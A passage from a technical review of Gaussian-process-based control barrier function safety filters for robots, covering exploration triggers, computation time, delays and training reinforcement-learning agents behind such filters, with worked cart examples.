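A real controller also holds each command for a sampling period T, so the filter needs an extra margin for the movement within one period. Suppose the cart is at x = 0.8 and holds a command of 0.1, exactly the limit there, for a tenth of a second. Moving at 0.4 metres per second, it reaches 0.84, where the limit is only 0.02. The margin for the cart is α times the top speed times T. With a top speed of 1.5, this is 0.3 for a period of a tenth of a second and 0.03 for a hundredth. Lederer and colleagues derive such a margin for their class of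 systems and fire the trigger earlier, at 1.7, so that the ratio cannot drop too far before the next chance to measure. Their theorem then requires a short enough period and a high enough action limit. A very high limit does not help, because it lets the system move further within one period.

In the cruise-control simulation, the effect of the wheel force varies with speed, and the model starts with a single reading. The continuous-time version took 116 readings, stopped measuring after about 13 seconds and settled close to the required gap of 25.2 metres. A comparison filter with periodic updates became infeasible after about 6 seconds and then violated the gap requirement. The sampled version, with a period of 0.01 seconds, took 77 readings and also kept the required gap. However, it stayed further back and never reached the desired speed, even on a clear road, because the commands it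 used to take measurements had become braking commands. With a period of 0.0001 seconds, the difference between the sampled and continuous-time versions almost disappeared.

These runs support the method more than the theorem, because the simulation limits the force to 20,000 newtons, while the theorem's formula requires more than 500,000 with the paper's settings, even if the car's safety margin never exceeds one metre. The formula uses the largest margin anywhere in the safe set, which occurs where the car does not need to brake, so a sharper proof could probably lower the required force substantially.

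The guarantee of Lederer and colleagues also weakens with each update. Their theorem gives a probability of 1 − δ for each interval between updates, so after N updates the guarantee is 1 − Nδ. With their δ of 0.01, the guarantee is 23 per cent after 77 updates, and there is none after 116. They suggest giving later updates a smaller share of the failure probability. If update N gets a share of 6δ/(π²N²), the shares add up to δ over all updates. The margin then grows only slowly, because β depends on δ through a logarithm. Castañeda and colleagues instead use an error bound that covers all updates together.

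### Starting from an infeasible filter

Both methods need a model that already passes the feasibility test at startup. Capone and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement. Their filter takes special measurements only when its program becomes infeasible. The system then applies the action with the highest *upper* bound on dh/dt, measures the result and updates the model, repeating these steps until the program has a solution.

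This is the optimistic rule from bandit problems, and it can choose the wrong action. Suppose the engineer doesn't know which way the cart's motor turns. Forward and reverse then look equally promising, so the rule may choose forward first. At 100 readings a second, a command of 0.5 plus the push moves the cart 8 millimetres towards the boundary before the next reading. That reading lowers the upper bound for forward, so the rule chooses reverse next.

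The time available depends on how soon the machine could reach the boundary. If the cart is at x = 0.55 and its speed never exceeds 1.5, it needs at least 0.3 seconds to reach it. The algorithm divides this time by the number of readings the theorem requires to get the sampling interval. If the program first becomes infeasible very near the boundary, the interval has to be extremely short.

Capone and colleagues changed this in their 2025 version. They add half of the assumed reserve ε, from the previous section, to the filter's condition. Exploration begins when no action satisfies this stricter condition with a margin, so the machine still has some distance left. The machine must also start far enough inside the safe set that αh is at least ε. For the cart, ε is 0.2 and the starting position can be at most x = 0.9.

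The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ and fast enough sampling, the system stays safe and stops exploring after a finite number of readings. When the stricter condition fails for every action, the action with the highest upper bound on dh/dt has a lower bound of at most −αh + ε/2. Its upper bound is at least −αh + ε, because the true dh/dt for some action is at least that large. The interval is therefore at least ε/2 wide, and its margin is at least ε/4. Each exploratory reading is thus taken where the model is still quite uncertain, and only finitely many such readings are possible for a GP with a bounded information gain.

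The resulting number of readings is very pessimistic. For the cart, with β = 6.6 and an information gain of 10 as before, the theorem requires about 58,000 readings. The cart could cross the remaining strip in a thirtieth of a second, so it would need well over a million readings a second. Yet with the corrected error bound, 27 readings at one spot are enough to bring the margin below 0.05. Capone and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their constants can be very conservative, and in their simulations they set the sampling interval by hand to a hundred-thousandth of a second.

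In the simulated cruise control, the algorithm had no model of the car, only ten readings for fitting the kernel. The program was often infeasible for the first 6 seconds, but the algorithm needed no more exploration after that, and the car kept a safe distance throughout the 100-second run. A simulated quadrotor recovered feasibility after about 2 seconds. It had two barrier functions, which the algorithm explored in turn, whereas the theorem covers only one. Its thrust limit was 15,000, with gravity at 9.81, so it could accelerate at about 1,500 times gravity. No real quadrotor could do this, and it makes a large reserve easy to assume in the simulation.

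Another test used 100 runs from random starting points, with a range of sampling rates. Both the optimistic rule and random actions sometimes failed at low rates, but the optimistic rule failed less often and needed fewer readings. This is good evidence for using the optimistic rule instead of random actions, but it doesn't establish how safe the rule is at sampling rates a real sensor can reach.

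### What an update does to the closed loop

Each new reading abruptly changes μ and the margin, so the filter's limit jumps. In the earlier example, the cart's speed limit at x = 0.8 went from 0.05 to 0.08. If the controller were commanding the maximum allowed speed, its command would jump too, and so would no longer be continuous in time. The safety proof still holds because h cannot jump. Between updates, the command varies smoothly enough with the state for the exponential argument to hold, and the value of h at the end of one interval is the starting value for the next. This works as long as only finitely many updates happen in any finite time. Lederer and colleagues prove this for their trigger, and a fixed sampling interval ensures it for Capone and colleagues. Castañeda and colleagues show only that a solution exists for some time.

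An update can also tighten the limit. Suppose the cart's model at x = 0.8 goes from μ = 0.2 with a margin of 0.15 to μ = 0.33 with a margin of 0.06. Both intervals contain the true push of 0.3. The second is narrower, but its upper end is 0.39 instead of 0.35, so the speed limit falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A command of 0.04 passes before the update and fails after it, although it is safe under the true push in both cases.

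The filter can avoid this by keeping the old model. If the error bound holds for all updates at once, the push lies in both intervals, and the cart can use the lower of the two upper ends. When the margin depends on the action, the filter can solve its program once with each model and apply whichever solution is closer to the proposed action. Any action the old model permitted at a given state then remains available there. This takes more memory and computing time but does not increase the failure probability.

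Filtering with the old model until the new one passes the test would also close a gap in the proof by Castañeda and colleagues. They say that their argument for readings along the safe direction also covers scheduled readings, but a scheduled reading can be taken at any command, not just along that direction. Take the cart with no data and β = 4.9. The predicted gain is 1 and β times its standard deviation is 0.98, so the test passes. Now suppose a scheduled reading is taken at a command of 0.5, during a push of −0.6, away from the boundary. The updated model fits a little of this push as a weaker motor, so the predicted gain falls to 0.954, while the threshold falls only to 0.961. The test then fails, even though every error bound still holds. Discarding the reading is not a proper fix, because selecting readings by their values biases the model. Keeping the reading but delaying the switch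 to the new model avoids both problems.

The proofs also assume that the data set only grows and the kernel stays the same. σ can rise again if the program refits the length scale or deletes old readings to save time, and deletion may also remove the braking data.

### What the engineer has to know beforehand

| Method | When it takes a special reading | Knowledge it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
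| Castañeda and colleagues, 2022 | λ reaches a threshold just below zero | a CBF for the true system; a model or data that already give one safe direction |
| Lederer and colleagues | the gain is no longer clearly larger than its margin | how the action enters the dynamics; a positive lower limit on the gain; a first model that passes the test; a sufficient action limit |
| Capone and colleagues, 2023 | the program has no solution | a CBF with a known reserve; the top speed of the state |
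| Capone and colleagues, 2025 | the stricter program has no room to spare | the same, and a start well inside the safe set |

All four also need the assumptions behind their error bounds, such as a norm limit or a correct GP prior. Capone and colleagues describe their method as working without a prior model or a backup controller, but assuming the reserve already requires strong knowledge of the system. If the engineer knows that the cart's motor can always overcome the push and which way the motor turns, full reverse is already a proven backup and exploration adds nothing to safety. Their method is useful when the engineer knows that some action will work but not which one.

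None of the four allows for dynamics that change during the run. If a car's brakes get wet, the old braking readings keep σ small, so no trigger fires. *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses sudden changes such as a new payload or a slippery road. It keeps a finite set of candidate models and compares their prediction errors over a short window of recent steps, so readings from before the change soon stop affecting the comparison. The filter can still fail until enough new readings have arrived.

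Predictive safety filters obtain recursive feasibility differently. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes them as accepting an action only if a backup trajectory can follow it and end in a set where the system can remain forever. The rest of that trajectory is still available at the next step, so a safe action exists without any special measurements. The final set can be small, such as the neighbourhood of a standstill. However, the filter must solve a larger optimisation problem at every time step, and with a learned model the backup trajectory has to allow for errors that build up along it.

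## Keeping the computation within the control period

An ordinary barrier filter can also run out of time. At 100 commands a second, it has 10 milliseconds to read the sensors, predict the residual and its margin, solve for the action and send it to the motor. Most of these tasks take about the same time at every step, but predicting the residual with a Gaussian process takes longer with every reading the process stores.

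### What one control step costs

The formulas for μ and σ both contain the inverse of K + s²I, an N × N matrix for N readings. In practice, programs factorise this matrix into a lower triangular matrix L times its transpose (the Cholesky decomposition). This takes less memory and somewhat less computation than a full inversion, but the computation still grows as N³ (*A Gaussian Process-based Streaming Algorithm for Prediction of Time Series*, 2024), because L has about N²/2 entries and each requires a sum of up to N products.

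Predictions take less computation once L exists. The mean is c(x)ᵀw, where w = (K + s²I)⁻¹y. Since w does not depend on x, the program stores it, and each query needs only N multiplications. The variance has c(x) on both sides of the inverse, so the program must solve Lv = c(x) for every new state and then compute σ² = k(x, x) − vᵀv. This triangular solve takes about N²/2 multiplications and as many additions. Adding a reading appends a row to L and takes about as much computation as the solve.

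For N = 1,000, on a modest processor that performs a billion additions or multiplications a second, the times are roughly:

| Task | Growth | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| factorise the matrix from scratch | N³ | 333 million | 333 ms |
| add one reading | N² | 1 million | 1 ms |
| compute σ at one state | N² | 1 million | 1 ms |
| compute μ at one state | N | 2,000 | 0.002 ms |

Computing the margin takes one more multiplication, and the closed-form filter takes only a few operations. If the computer is not on the machine, communication over a fast network adds about a millisecond (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2026, *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays*). The cart's step therefore takes about 3 milliseconds, well within its 10-millisecond control period.

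But the cart collects 1,000 readings in ten seconds, and after about 21 seconds, updating the model and computing σ take up the whole control period. At 1,000 commands a second, computing σ alone would take the whole period with just the first 1,000 readings. *Personalized Rehabilitation Robotics based on Online Learning Control* (2021) attributes the fact that exact GPs usually become too slow for learning inside a control loop to this quadratic growth in computation time.

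Two other choices add computation time. Changing the kernel's length scale changes every entry of K, so each value the engineer tries needs a new factorisation. Trying 50 values with 1,000 readings would take 17 seconds. If the action's effect is uncertain, the filter needs the matrix C(x) instead of a single σ. It must then solve one triangular system for the drift and one for each action, or five for a quadrotor with four actions. After that, the cone solver can try different actions without querying the GP again.

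### Using less data or a simpler model

The simplest way to shorten the computation is to keep only the latest readings. With a window of 100, computing σ takes 0.01 milliseconds, but the model uses only the last second of data. When the cart returns to a place it left earlier, σ there may be as high as it was before any data was collected. The margin then widens, so the filter becomes more conservative but not less safe.

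The probabilistic bounds need adjusting for a sliding window, because Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem assumes that the data set only grows, and the window effectively starts a new data set each time it drops a reading. The engineer can split the failure probability among the windows, as for the model updates in the previous section. After an hour at 100 readings a second, this raises the multiplier β from 6.6 to about 10.

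Another approach is to summarise all N readings with a smaller number M of inducing points, which are artificial data points that the algorithm places to reproduce the full model as well as possible. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of operations as order NM² for training and M² for a prediction. With 1,000 readings and 50 inducing points, that is about 2.5 million operations for training and 2,500 for a prediction.

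The theorems' error bound applies to the exact GP mean and σ, and summarizing the data with a sparse GP changes both. In some versions, σ goes to zero far from the inducing points, so the filter would treat the model as most accurate where it has the least information. Dai and colleagues describe error bounds for such sparse GPs as an open problem. *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models* (2024) nevertheless uses a sparse GP in a high-order barrier filter. It gives old data less weight and updates a single inducing point from the new samples. The paper claims a rigorous lower bound on the probability of safety, but that claim depends on the sparse model's σ being large enough. The experiments include obstacle avoidance with a real seven-joint robot, but a successful run cannot establish this.

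Random features replace the kernel with a fixed set of randomly chosen waves, perhaps 200, and fit one weight to each. The computation per reading then depends on the number of waves and not on N. But with only 200 weights to fit, the model's estimated uncertainty can become small everywhere after a few thousand readings, even in states the machine has never visited. A bound derived for the original kernel does not cover this error.

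### Many small models

Local GPs keep the exact formulas but apply them to small groups of readings. *Real-Time Regression with Dividing Local Gaussian Processes* (2020) starts with one GP and limits its size. When the GP is full, the algorithm creates two smaller ones and randomly assigns each reading to one of them, with probabilities that depend on the reading's position. Repeated splits form a tree, and each new reading is randomly routed down it to a small model at the end of a branch. LoG-GP, short for locally growing random trees of Gaussian processes, works the same way. *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems* (2022) reports that, for N readings, LoG-GP needs computation of order log N for an update, with rates of up to 1,000 updates a second, and order log² N for a prediction. The actual amount of computation depends on the tree's shape,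 which depends on the order in which the readings arrive.

The error bound survives because each small model is an exact GP on part of the data. Suppose the prediction is a weighted average of the local means μ_i, with nonnegative weights ω_i that add up to one. The error of an average is at most the average of the errors, so

|d − Σ ω_i μ_i| ≤ β Σ ω_i σ_i

as long as every local bound holds. The price is a smaller failure probability for each model and a larger σ, because each model ignores its neighbours' readings. If two models share 100 readings of the same spot equally, σ there is about 40 per cent higher than in a single GP.

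Some methods of combining local models also calculate a joint σ as if the models were independent sources of evidence. For example, two models with σ = 0.1 may give a joint σ of 0.07. A filter that relies on the bound above has to use the weighted average of the models' σ values instead, which is 0.1 in this case.

Yang and colleagues argue that LoG-GP works poorly with many inputs because it divides the data along one dimension at a time. Their method, SkyGP, tracks the average position of each local model's readings and uses the kernel to find a nearby model for each new reading. When that model is full, the fast version starts a new one, while the dense version may replace an old reading. On a robot-arm data set with 21 inputs, the dense version had a normalised squared error of 0.017 using up to four models per prediction, compared with 0.044 for LoG-GP.

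The reported times are harder to interpret. For models of at most 50 readings, Yang and colleagues give average update times of 40 milliseconds for the fast version of SkyGP and 200 to 240 milliseconds for LoG-GP. Predictions with the fast version took another 150 to 350 milliseconds. Dai and colleagues cite about 40 milliseconds for SkyGP and 200 for LoG-GP on a standard laptop, which match only the update times. They compare these figures with the 1-millisecond cycle of a Franka robot arm and conclude that computation causes far more delay than communication.

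The times listed in seconds may really be in milliseconds, which would make all of them plausible. Updating a model of 50 readings takes a few thousand operations, which should take microseconds, and LoG-GP could not reach 1,000 updates a second if each took 0.2 seconds. The same comparison lists 18 seconds per prediction and 7 per update for a method with 200 random features. At that speed, processing 20,000 readings would take almost six days. If the unit is milliseconds, a SkyGP update takes less time than sending a message, and the conclusion about delays is reversed for models this small. An engineer should time the method on the machine's own computer before choosing an architecture based on these figures.

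### A model of fixed size

Gutierrez and Hoagg criticise LoG-GP because its model keeps growing. Theirs always contains exactly p readings, divided into a local group, which keeps the model accurate near the current state, and a global group, which preserves what it has learned elsewhere. Each new reading joins the local group, and the algorithm then makes room for it:

1. For each local reading, compute the weight with which it enters the prediction at the current state. Move the reading with the smallest weight, ignoring the sign, to the global group.
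2. For each reading in the global group, add up its kernel values with all stored readings. Delete the one with the largest sum, because the others make it the most redundant.

Suppose the cart has stored global readings at x = 0.1 and 0.4 and local readings at 0.5 and 0.7, and it takes a new one at 0.8. With the cart's usual kernel, the local weights are −0.80 and 1.20, so the reading at 0.5 moves to the global group. It has the largest sum in that group because it is close to both 0.4 and 0.7, so the algorithm deletes it, leaving readings at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. A rule based on age might have deleted the reading at 0.1, which is the only information about that end of the track.

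The rule does not depend on a reading's age, so if the push changes during the run, an isolated reading from before the change can stay in the model indefinitely. The method's guarantee does not cover this case, because the method assumes that the residual depends only on the state.

Gutierrez and Hoagg use a deterministic error bound, which makes deleting readings easier to justify than a probabilistic bound would. If the noise limit is correct, the bound holds for any subset of the readings, however the algorithm chose them. It also lets them fill the initial data set with p copies of one reading, which a bound that assumes independent noise would not allow.

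The update avoids a new matrix inversion. Let P be the stored inverse of K + s²I, and suppose the algorithm deletes reading l. Let P₋ be P without row and column l, let r be column l without its own entry, and let P_ll be that entry. The inverse for the remaining readings is

P′ = P₋ − r rᵀ / P_ll.

To add a reading at x, let c be its kernel values with the remaining readings, and compute

z = P′c and τ = k(x, x) + s² − cᵀz.

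Here τ is the variance that the reduced model predicts for the new measurement, including noise. The new inverse has P′ + z zᵀ/τ as its main block, −z/τ as its last row and column, and 1/τ in the corner. These steps take at most order p² operations. For p = 100, choosing the readings, updating the inverse and computing σ take about 50,000 multiplications and as many additions, or 0.1 milliseconds on the processor assumed above. Rounding errors can build up in an inverse that the program only updates, so recomputing P in the background from time to time would be sensible.

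Each update would still make the filter's limit jump. Gutierrez and Hoagg therefore blend the old model into the new one with a weight ξ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

μ = ξ μ_new + (1 − ξ) μ_old

and they blend the margin in the same way. If both error bounds hold, the blended bound holds too, by the same argument as for averages of local models.

Blending suits a controller that acts continuously. In the simulations, each blend starts at a sampling instant and lasts 0.1 ms, but the controller computes a command only once per millisecond and holds it. If the controller computes the command exactly at the sampling instant, the blending weight ξ is still zero, so the filter always uses the older model and the command still jumps.

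### Two simulations at 1,000 commands a second

Both simulations use 100 readings, half of them local, with a new reading every millisecond. In the first, a pendulum must stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a reference that swings to 99 per cent of that limit. The model must learn the friction, the drag and a spring-like restoring force. In the second, a 10-kilogram wheeled robot drives to a series of goals on a slope while staying within speed limits and avoiding four round obstacles and the surrounding walls.

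Gutierrez and Hoagg compare three arrangements, all of which satisfied every safety limit:

| Learned model used by | Pendulum | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| filter and controller | followed the reference | reached its goals |
| filter only | did not follow the reference | did not track its goals |
| controller only | followed it except near the limits | filter permanently active, poor tracking |

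In the last arrangement, the filter kept its initial estimate of zero and its initial margin throughout, so it overrode the controller all the time. The robot was safe but could not do its job, even though its controller had an accurate model.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of learning. With the paper's settings, the initial margin for the robot's forward acceleration is about 1,005 metres per second squared. The true residual, calculated from the simulated friction and slope, never exceeds about 5 within the speed limit. An engineer could have set a fixed margin of 10 from a rough knowledge of the slope. The experiment shows that the learned margin shrinks enough to be useful, but does not compare that margin with a reasonable fixed one.

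The rate of 1,000 commands a second is also a setting of the simulation. Simulated time can stop during each calculation, so a controller could take a full second to compute each command and still run at 1,000 hertz in the simulation. Gutierrez and Hoagg give no computing times. The operation count suggests that a real processor could compute commands at that rate, but a measurement would also include the time for sensor processing, memory access and other programs on the same computer.

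Tests on real hardware give better evidence, although a loop rate shows only that the calculation usually finished in time. Pan and colleagues flew their quadrotor from a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 9 275HX processor. They ran control, margin and learning in separate loops and report the loop rates. In their simulations, an older adaptive barrier filter that reprocesses its stored data at every step could use only half a second of history when sending 100 commands a second.

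### What delay does to safety

If the push on the cart is constant and known exactly, the cart stays within the boundary when each command is held for a sampling period T, as long as αT is at most 1. With α = 2 and T = 0.1 seconds, a cart driving at its speed limit covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each period. If the push changes during the period, the filter needs the sampling margin of Lederer and colleagues from the previous section.

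Waiting for the GP is more dangerous, because the command then depends on an old state. If the cart starts from rest at x = 0 and every command is based on its position 0.4 seconds earlier, it reaches x = 1.30, even though the filter's model of the push is still exact. For this cart, a constant delay longer than 0.37/α causes an overshoot. This limit is 0.18 seconds for α = 2 and 0.037 seconds for α = 10. A larger α reduces the overshoot from a wrong model, as in the first cart example, but requires faster computation.

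The filter can avoid this delay by running in its own loop with the current state and the latest finished prediction. In the scheme Dai and colleagues analyse, each prediction is between one and two computing times old when the controller uses it. If a computation takes 40 milliseconds, the prediction can be 80 milliseconds old, and a cart moving at 0.5 metres per second can travel up to 4 centimetres in that time. If the push changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of track, the filter needs an extra margin of 0.02 metres per second. With a computing time of 200 milliseconds, it needs 0.1 metres per second, a third of the push.

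Dai and colleagues derive a looser bound for a controller that tracks a trajectory. It includes a term that grows with the square root of the distance travelled. For the cart with a norm limit of 1, their formula gives 0.25 metres per second for the same 4 centimetres. Halving the delay would reduce this figure by only 30 per cent.

It is better to send the filter the model itself, so that the filter can compute μ and σ at the current state. If the push depends only on position, an old model is still valid, because its σ reflects only the readings it has processed. Slow learning then makes the filter more conservative but not less safe. But if the push also changes over time, the old model can be wrong by more than its margin, so Pan and colleagues recompute their margin from fresh data between model updates.

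An update can also delay the next prediction when both run on the same processor. *Can Learning Deteriorate Control?* (2023) accounts for these delays in deciding when to update, and finds that online learning can then have advantages over a model trained beforehand. Dai and colleagues use separate triggers for new commands and model updates because computing a command is much faster than learning.

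Their guarantee requires a known upper limit on computing time, and they acknowledge that a real computer may occasionally exceed it. The average computing time is therefore not enough to choose the control period. If the learning loop is late, the filter can continue with the previous model. If the filter is late, the motor keeps the old command, and during a 50-millisecond delay a cart moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 4 centimetres. A simple timer on the motor controller could switch to a proven backup action after a missed deadline.

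## Training a reinforcement-learning agent behind the filter

So far the controller proposing the actions has stayed the same while the model improved, but a reinforcement-learning agent also changes during training. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect more reward over time. Without a filter, it learns that an action is harmful by taking it. On a real machine it therefore needs a filter most at the start of training, when the learned model that the filter relies on is also least accurate. The filter also complicates learning because it replaces some of the agent's actions, so the agent sees the results of actions it didn't choose.

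In 2019 Cheng and colleagues presented RL-CBF, which they describe as the first algorithm to combine CBF controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. The agent improves its policy from rewards alone, without a model of the system, while RL-CBF learns a model for the filter to use.

### How RL-CBF works

Training runs in episodes, which are separate trials of limited length. Within an episode the state s moves in discrete steps, and a GP learns the part of each step that the nominal model f(s) + g(s)u misses. The barrier function is linear in the state, h = pᵀs + q, so its value one step ahead is linear in the action. Given the agent's proposal u, the filter looks for the smallest correction a:

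minimise ‖a‖ + Kε

subject to pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)(u + a) + μ(s)) − 2|p|ᵀσ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε

and to the limits of the actuators. Here |p| contains the absolute values of the entries of p, ε is the slack, and K is a huge number such as 10¹². The penalty is proportional to the slack, so the filter uses slack only as a last resort. For the cart with steps of a tenth of a second, η = 0.2 gives the same speed limits as α = 2.

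Between episodes, the algorithm updates the policy from the rewards and refits the GP to about the latest 1,000 readings. This keeps the slow matrix factorisation out of the control loop, but a new reading can't narrow the safety margin until the next episode.

RL-CBF also folds past corrections into the policy. In episode k the machine receives

u_k = (output of policy k) + (sum of the corrections from episodes 0 to k − 1) + (new correction).

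Without the middle term, the learning algorithm would keep improving a policy that the machine never follows. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy would drive it into an obstacle while the filter steers around it. The next policy update should start from the filter's steering. For the cart at x = 0.8, suppose the first policy proposes 0.5 and the filter cuts this to 0.1. From the next episode on, the proposal includes the correction of −0.4, so the agent explores around 0.1.

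Computing the sum exactly would require storing every past policy and solving one quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a neural network to approximate the sum. The network's output still passes through the filter, so its errors can waste training time but don't weaken the safety guarantee.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the program has a solution without slack at every safe state, the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. If some states require slack, but never more than ε_max anywhere in the enlarged set h ≥ −ε_max/η, that set is forward invariant with the same probability. The proof adds ε_max/η to h, which turns the relaxed condition back into an ordinary barrier condition. With a slack of at most 1 centimetre per step, the cart would go at most 5 centimetres past the line. The probability comes from the GP's interval at a single state, so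 it has the weakness described earlier for whole runs.

The theorem also limits how much performance can drop from one update to the next if the agent uses TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change the policy. This bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the per-step discount factor for future rewards. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 10,000, so the bound permits large drops. The bound applies to the agent's proposals before the current correction, and it may not hold once the neural network replaces the exact sum.

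Both safety results assume that a valid h is given. Cheng and colleagues call this a significant assumption, because without a valid h the machine may reach states where it can't remain safe. Finding one is still an open problem in much of this literature. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main challenge as constructing a valid h under limited actions, rather than using it.

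### The pendulum and the five cars

The first simulation is a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright. Its true mass and length are both 1, but the nominal model uses 1.4 for both. Cheng and colleagues ran TRPO and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), each with and without RL-CBF. The filtered agents never left the safe region and quickly came close to the best possible performance. The unfiltered agents violated the limit severely while learning and only sometimes found an equally good controller. In the first episode, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region, and by the last episode it no longer intervened.

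The nominal model overestimates the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent, which is a less severe test than underestimating them by the same amount. The torque needed to hold a leaning pendulum is proportional to mass times length, so the model overestimates it by a factor of 1.96, and a filter that relies on this model pushes back harder than necessary.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment either. The effect of torque on the pendulum's acceleration is 3 in the true system and 1.09 in the nominal model, so the residual depends on the action, and a GP of the state alone can't represent that dependence. After an episode of hard inward pushes, the next filter could apply too little torque. No such failure occurred, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. An angle limit alone also doesn't define a forward invariant set, because the pendulum can be moving too fast to stop before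 the limit. With the torque limit of 15, it can slow down by at most 45 radians per second squared, so from 3 radians per second it needs at least 0.1 radian to stop.

In the second simulation, the agent controls the fourth of five cars in a line and tries to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 metres, and the reward encourages a gap of 3 metres. The agent's model leaves out the car's drag and is inaccurate about the drivers ahead and behind, and every acceleration includes random noise. There were no violations with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster and performed better with the filter. DDPG failed to find a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe. This is good evidence that safety doesn't depend on successful learning.

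All the baselines were unfiltered, so these experiments show the value of having a filter but not how much the GP contributes. Measuring that would require a comparison with a filter that keeps the nominal model and a fixed margin.

### Which action should get the credit?

When the cart's agent proposes 0.5 at x = 0.8 and the filter sends 0.1, the learning algorithm has to attribute the resulting reward to one of these two actions. Many algorithms use an actor neural network, which proposes actions, and a critic neural network, which estimates the long-run reward of taking an action in a state. They then shift the actor's proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

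The simplest choice is to attribute the reward to the action the agent proposed and treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm and any guarantees it has stay unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses the drawback, which it calls action aliasing. If the filter caps the action at 0.1, proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 all become 0.1 and earn the same reward. The ideal critic is therefore flat above 0.1 and provides no gradient for lowering the proposal. A filter can also change its output sharply near unsafe states. The agent encounters this as an abrupt change in the dynamics, which is hard to learn.

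Crediting the reward to the executed action trains the critic on what the machine actually did. But the critic then has no data on actions above 0.1 at this state, and the actor's update still uses the critic's value estimate for 0.5.

Algorithms that adjust the probability of each sampled action have a different problem when trained on executed actions. Suppose the agent draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The update multiplies each reward by (action − mean)/0.1². This factor averages zero over the proposals, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update. But if the filter replaces every proposal with 0.1, the factor for the executed action is always −40. Positive rewards then lower the mean sharply and negative rewards raise it, whatever the agent proposed. RL-CBF avoids this by shifting the proposals themselves.

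Another reason to train the critic on executed actions is that many algorithms reuse old transitions, which may have been recorded before the filter adapted. In the earlier example, the cart's limit at x = 0.8 rose from 0.05 to 0.08 as the model improved. The old record "proposed 0.5, moved at 0.35" is now wrong, because the same proposal moves the cart at 0.38, but the record "commanded 0.05, moved at 0.35" is still correct.

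Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. This gives the actor a slope to follow where the critic would otherwise be flat. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none, and experiments on a real quadrotor confirmed this. The penalty doesn't reduce the best reward a deterministic policy can achieve, because the agent can propose exactly what the filter would have sent. An agent that keeps exploring still incurs penalties. If its proposals are centred on the limit with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average correction is 0.04, so it learns to centre them inside the limit. Stored penalties become too high when the margin shrinks, so the engineer should recompute them with the current filter.

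### Differentiating through the filter

The actor can also account for the filter directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) train the critic on executed actions and differentiate the quadratic program to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. They object that RL-CBF's imitation network can be inaccurate and its linear barrier functions can describe only flat-sided obstacles.

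For a single constraint without slack, the derivative follows from the closed-form filter. While the filter is intervening, it is

I − nnᵀ

where n is the unit vector in the direction of the correction. For a robot driving at an angle into a wall, changes along the wall still reach the actor, while changes towards the wall disappear. For the cart, which has only one action, the derivative is zero whenever the filter intervenes.

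Markgraf and colleagues find that aliasing does more harm when training differentiates through the filter than when the filter is part of the environment, where the critic's approximation softens the effect. The usual fix is an extra training term that penalises the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With suitable fixes, differentiating through the filter matched or beat treating it as part of the environment across a range of tasks. They also prove that the two approaches have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, so the choice mainly affects how well the agent learns. Their theory treats the set of safe actions as given and doesn't include a model learned during operation.

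Emam and colleagues learn the dynamics by fitting one Gaussian process for each state variable. They refit these repeatedly during training and use a margin of two standard deviations. They also use the model to generate artificial trajectories as extra training data for the agent, and keep them short because model errors build up. Errors in this data can make the agent worse at its task, but the filter still checks every real action.

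Emam and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with ten random seeds each, and no run violated a safety limit. In the first, a wheeled robot drove around circular obstacles on a slope that its model did not include. Differentiating through the filter helped only slightly, which they attribute to the filter's smooth behaviour near circular obstacles. The artificial data helped more. In the second, an agent again controlled the fourth of five cars, and their method learned much faster than the baselines. A baseline that credited the agent's proposed actions and had no imitation network failed to learn a meaningful policy in several trials.

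The fourth car's only action is its acceleration, so the derivative is practically zero whenever the filter intervenes. The improvement there more likely comes from training the critic on executed actions.

Crediting executed actions can make an agent perform poorly when the constraints change, because the critic learns low values around the training obstacles, where the filter interferes. In 200 new obstacle layouts, the wheeled robot reached its goal in only 17 per cent of cases. Emam and colleagues changed the critic's training so that it still credits the executed action at the current step but ignores the filter when estimating future rewards. This raised the success rate to 63 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for an agent trained without obstacles. In a similar test with a planar quadcopter, the change raised the rate from 52 to 69 per cent. An adaptive filter probably causes a mild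 form of the same problem, since an agent trained behind a wide margin may keep avoiding states that the filter later allows.

### Removing the filter after training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the filter only during training. They want humanoid robots to act without it, because these robots have little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of their own state. During training, the agent's reward includes the extra term

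min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/w²) − 1

where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe the filtered one and w a fixed width. The first part measures how far the proposal violates the barrier condition, and the rest grows with the size of the correction. For the cart's proposal of 0.5 with a limit of 0.1 and w = 0.5, the parts are −0.40 and −0.47. In their navigation test the whole term has a weight of 100, while reaching the goal earns 1.

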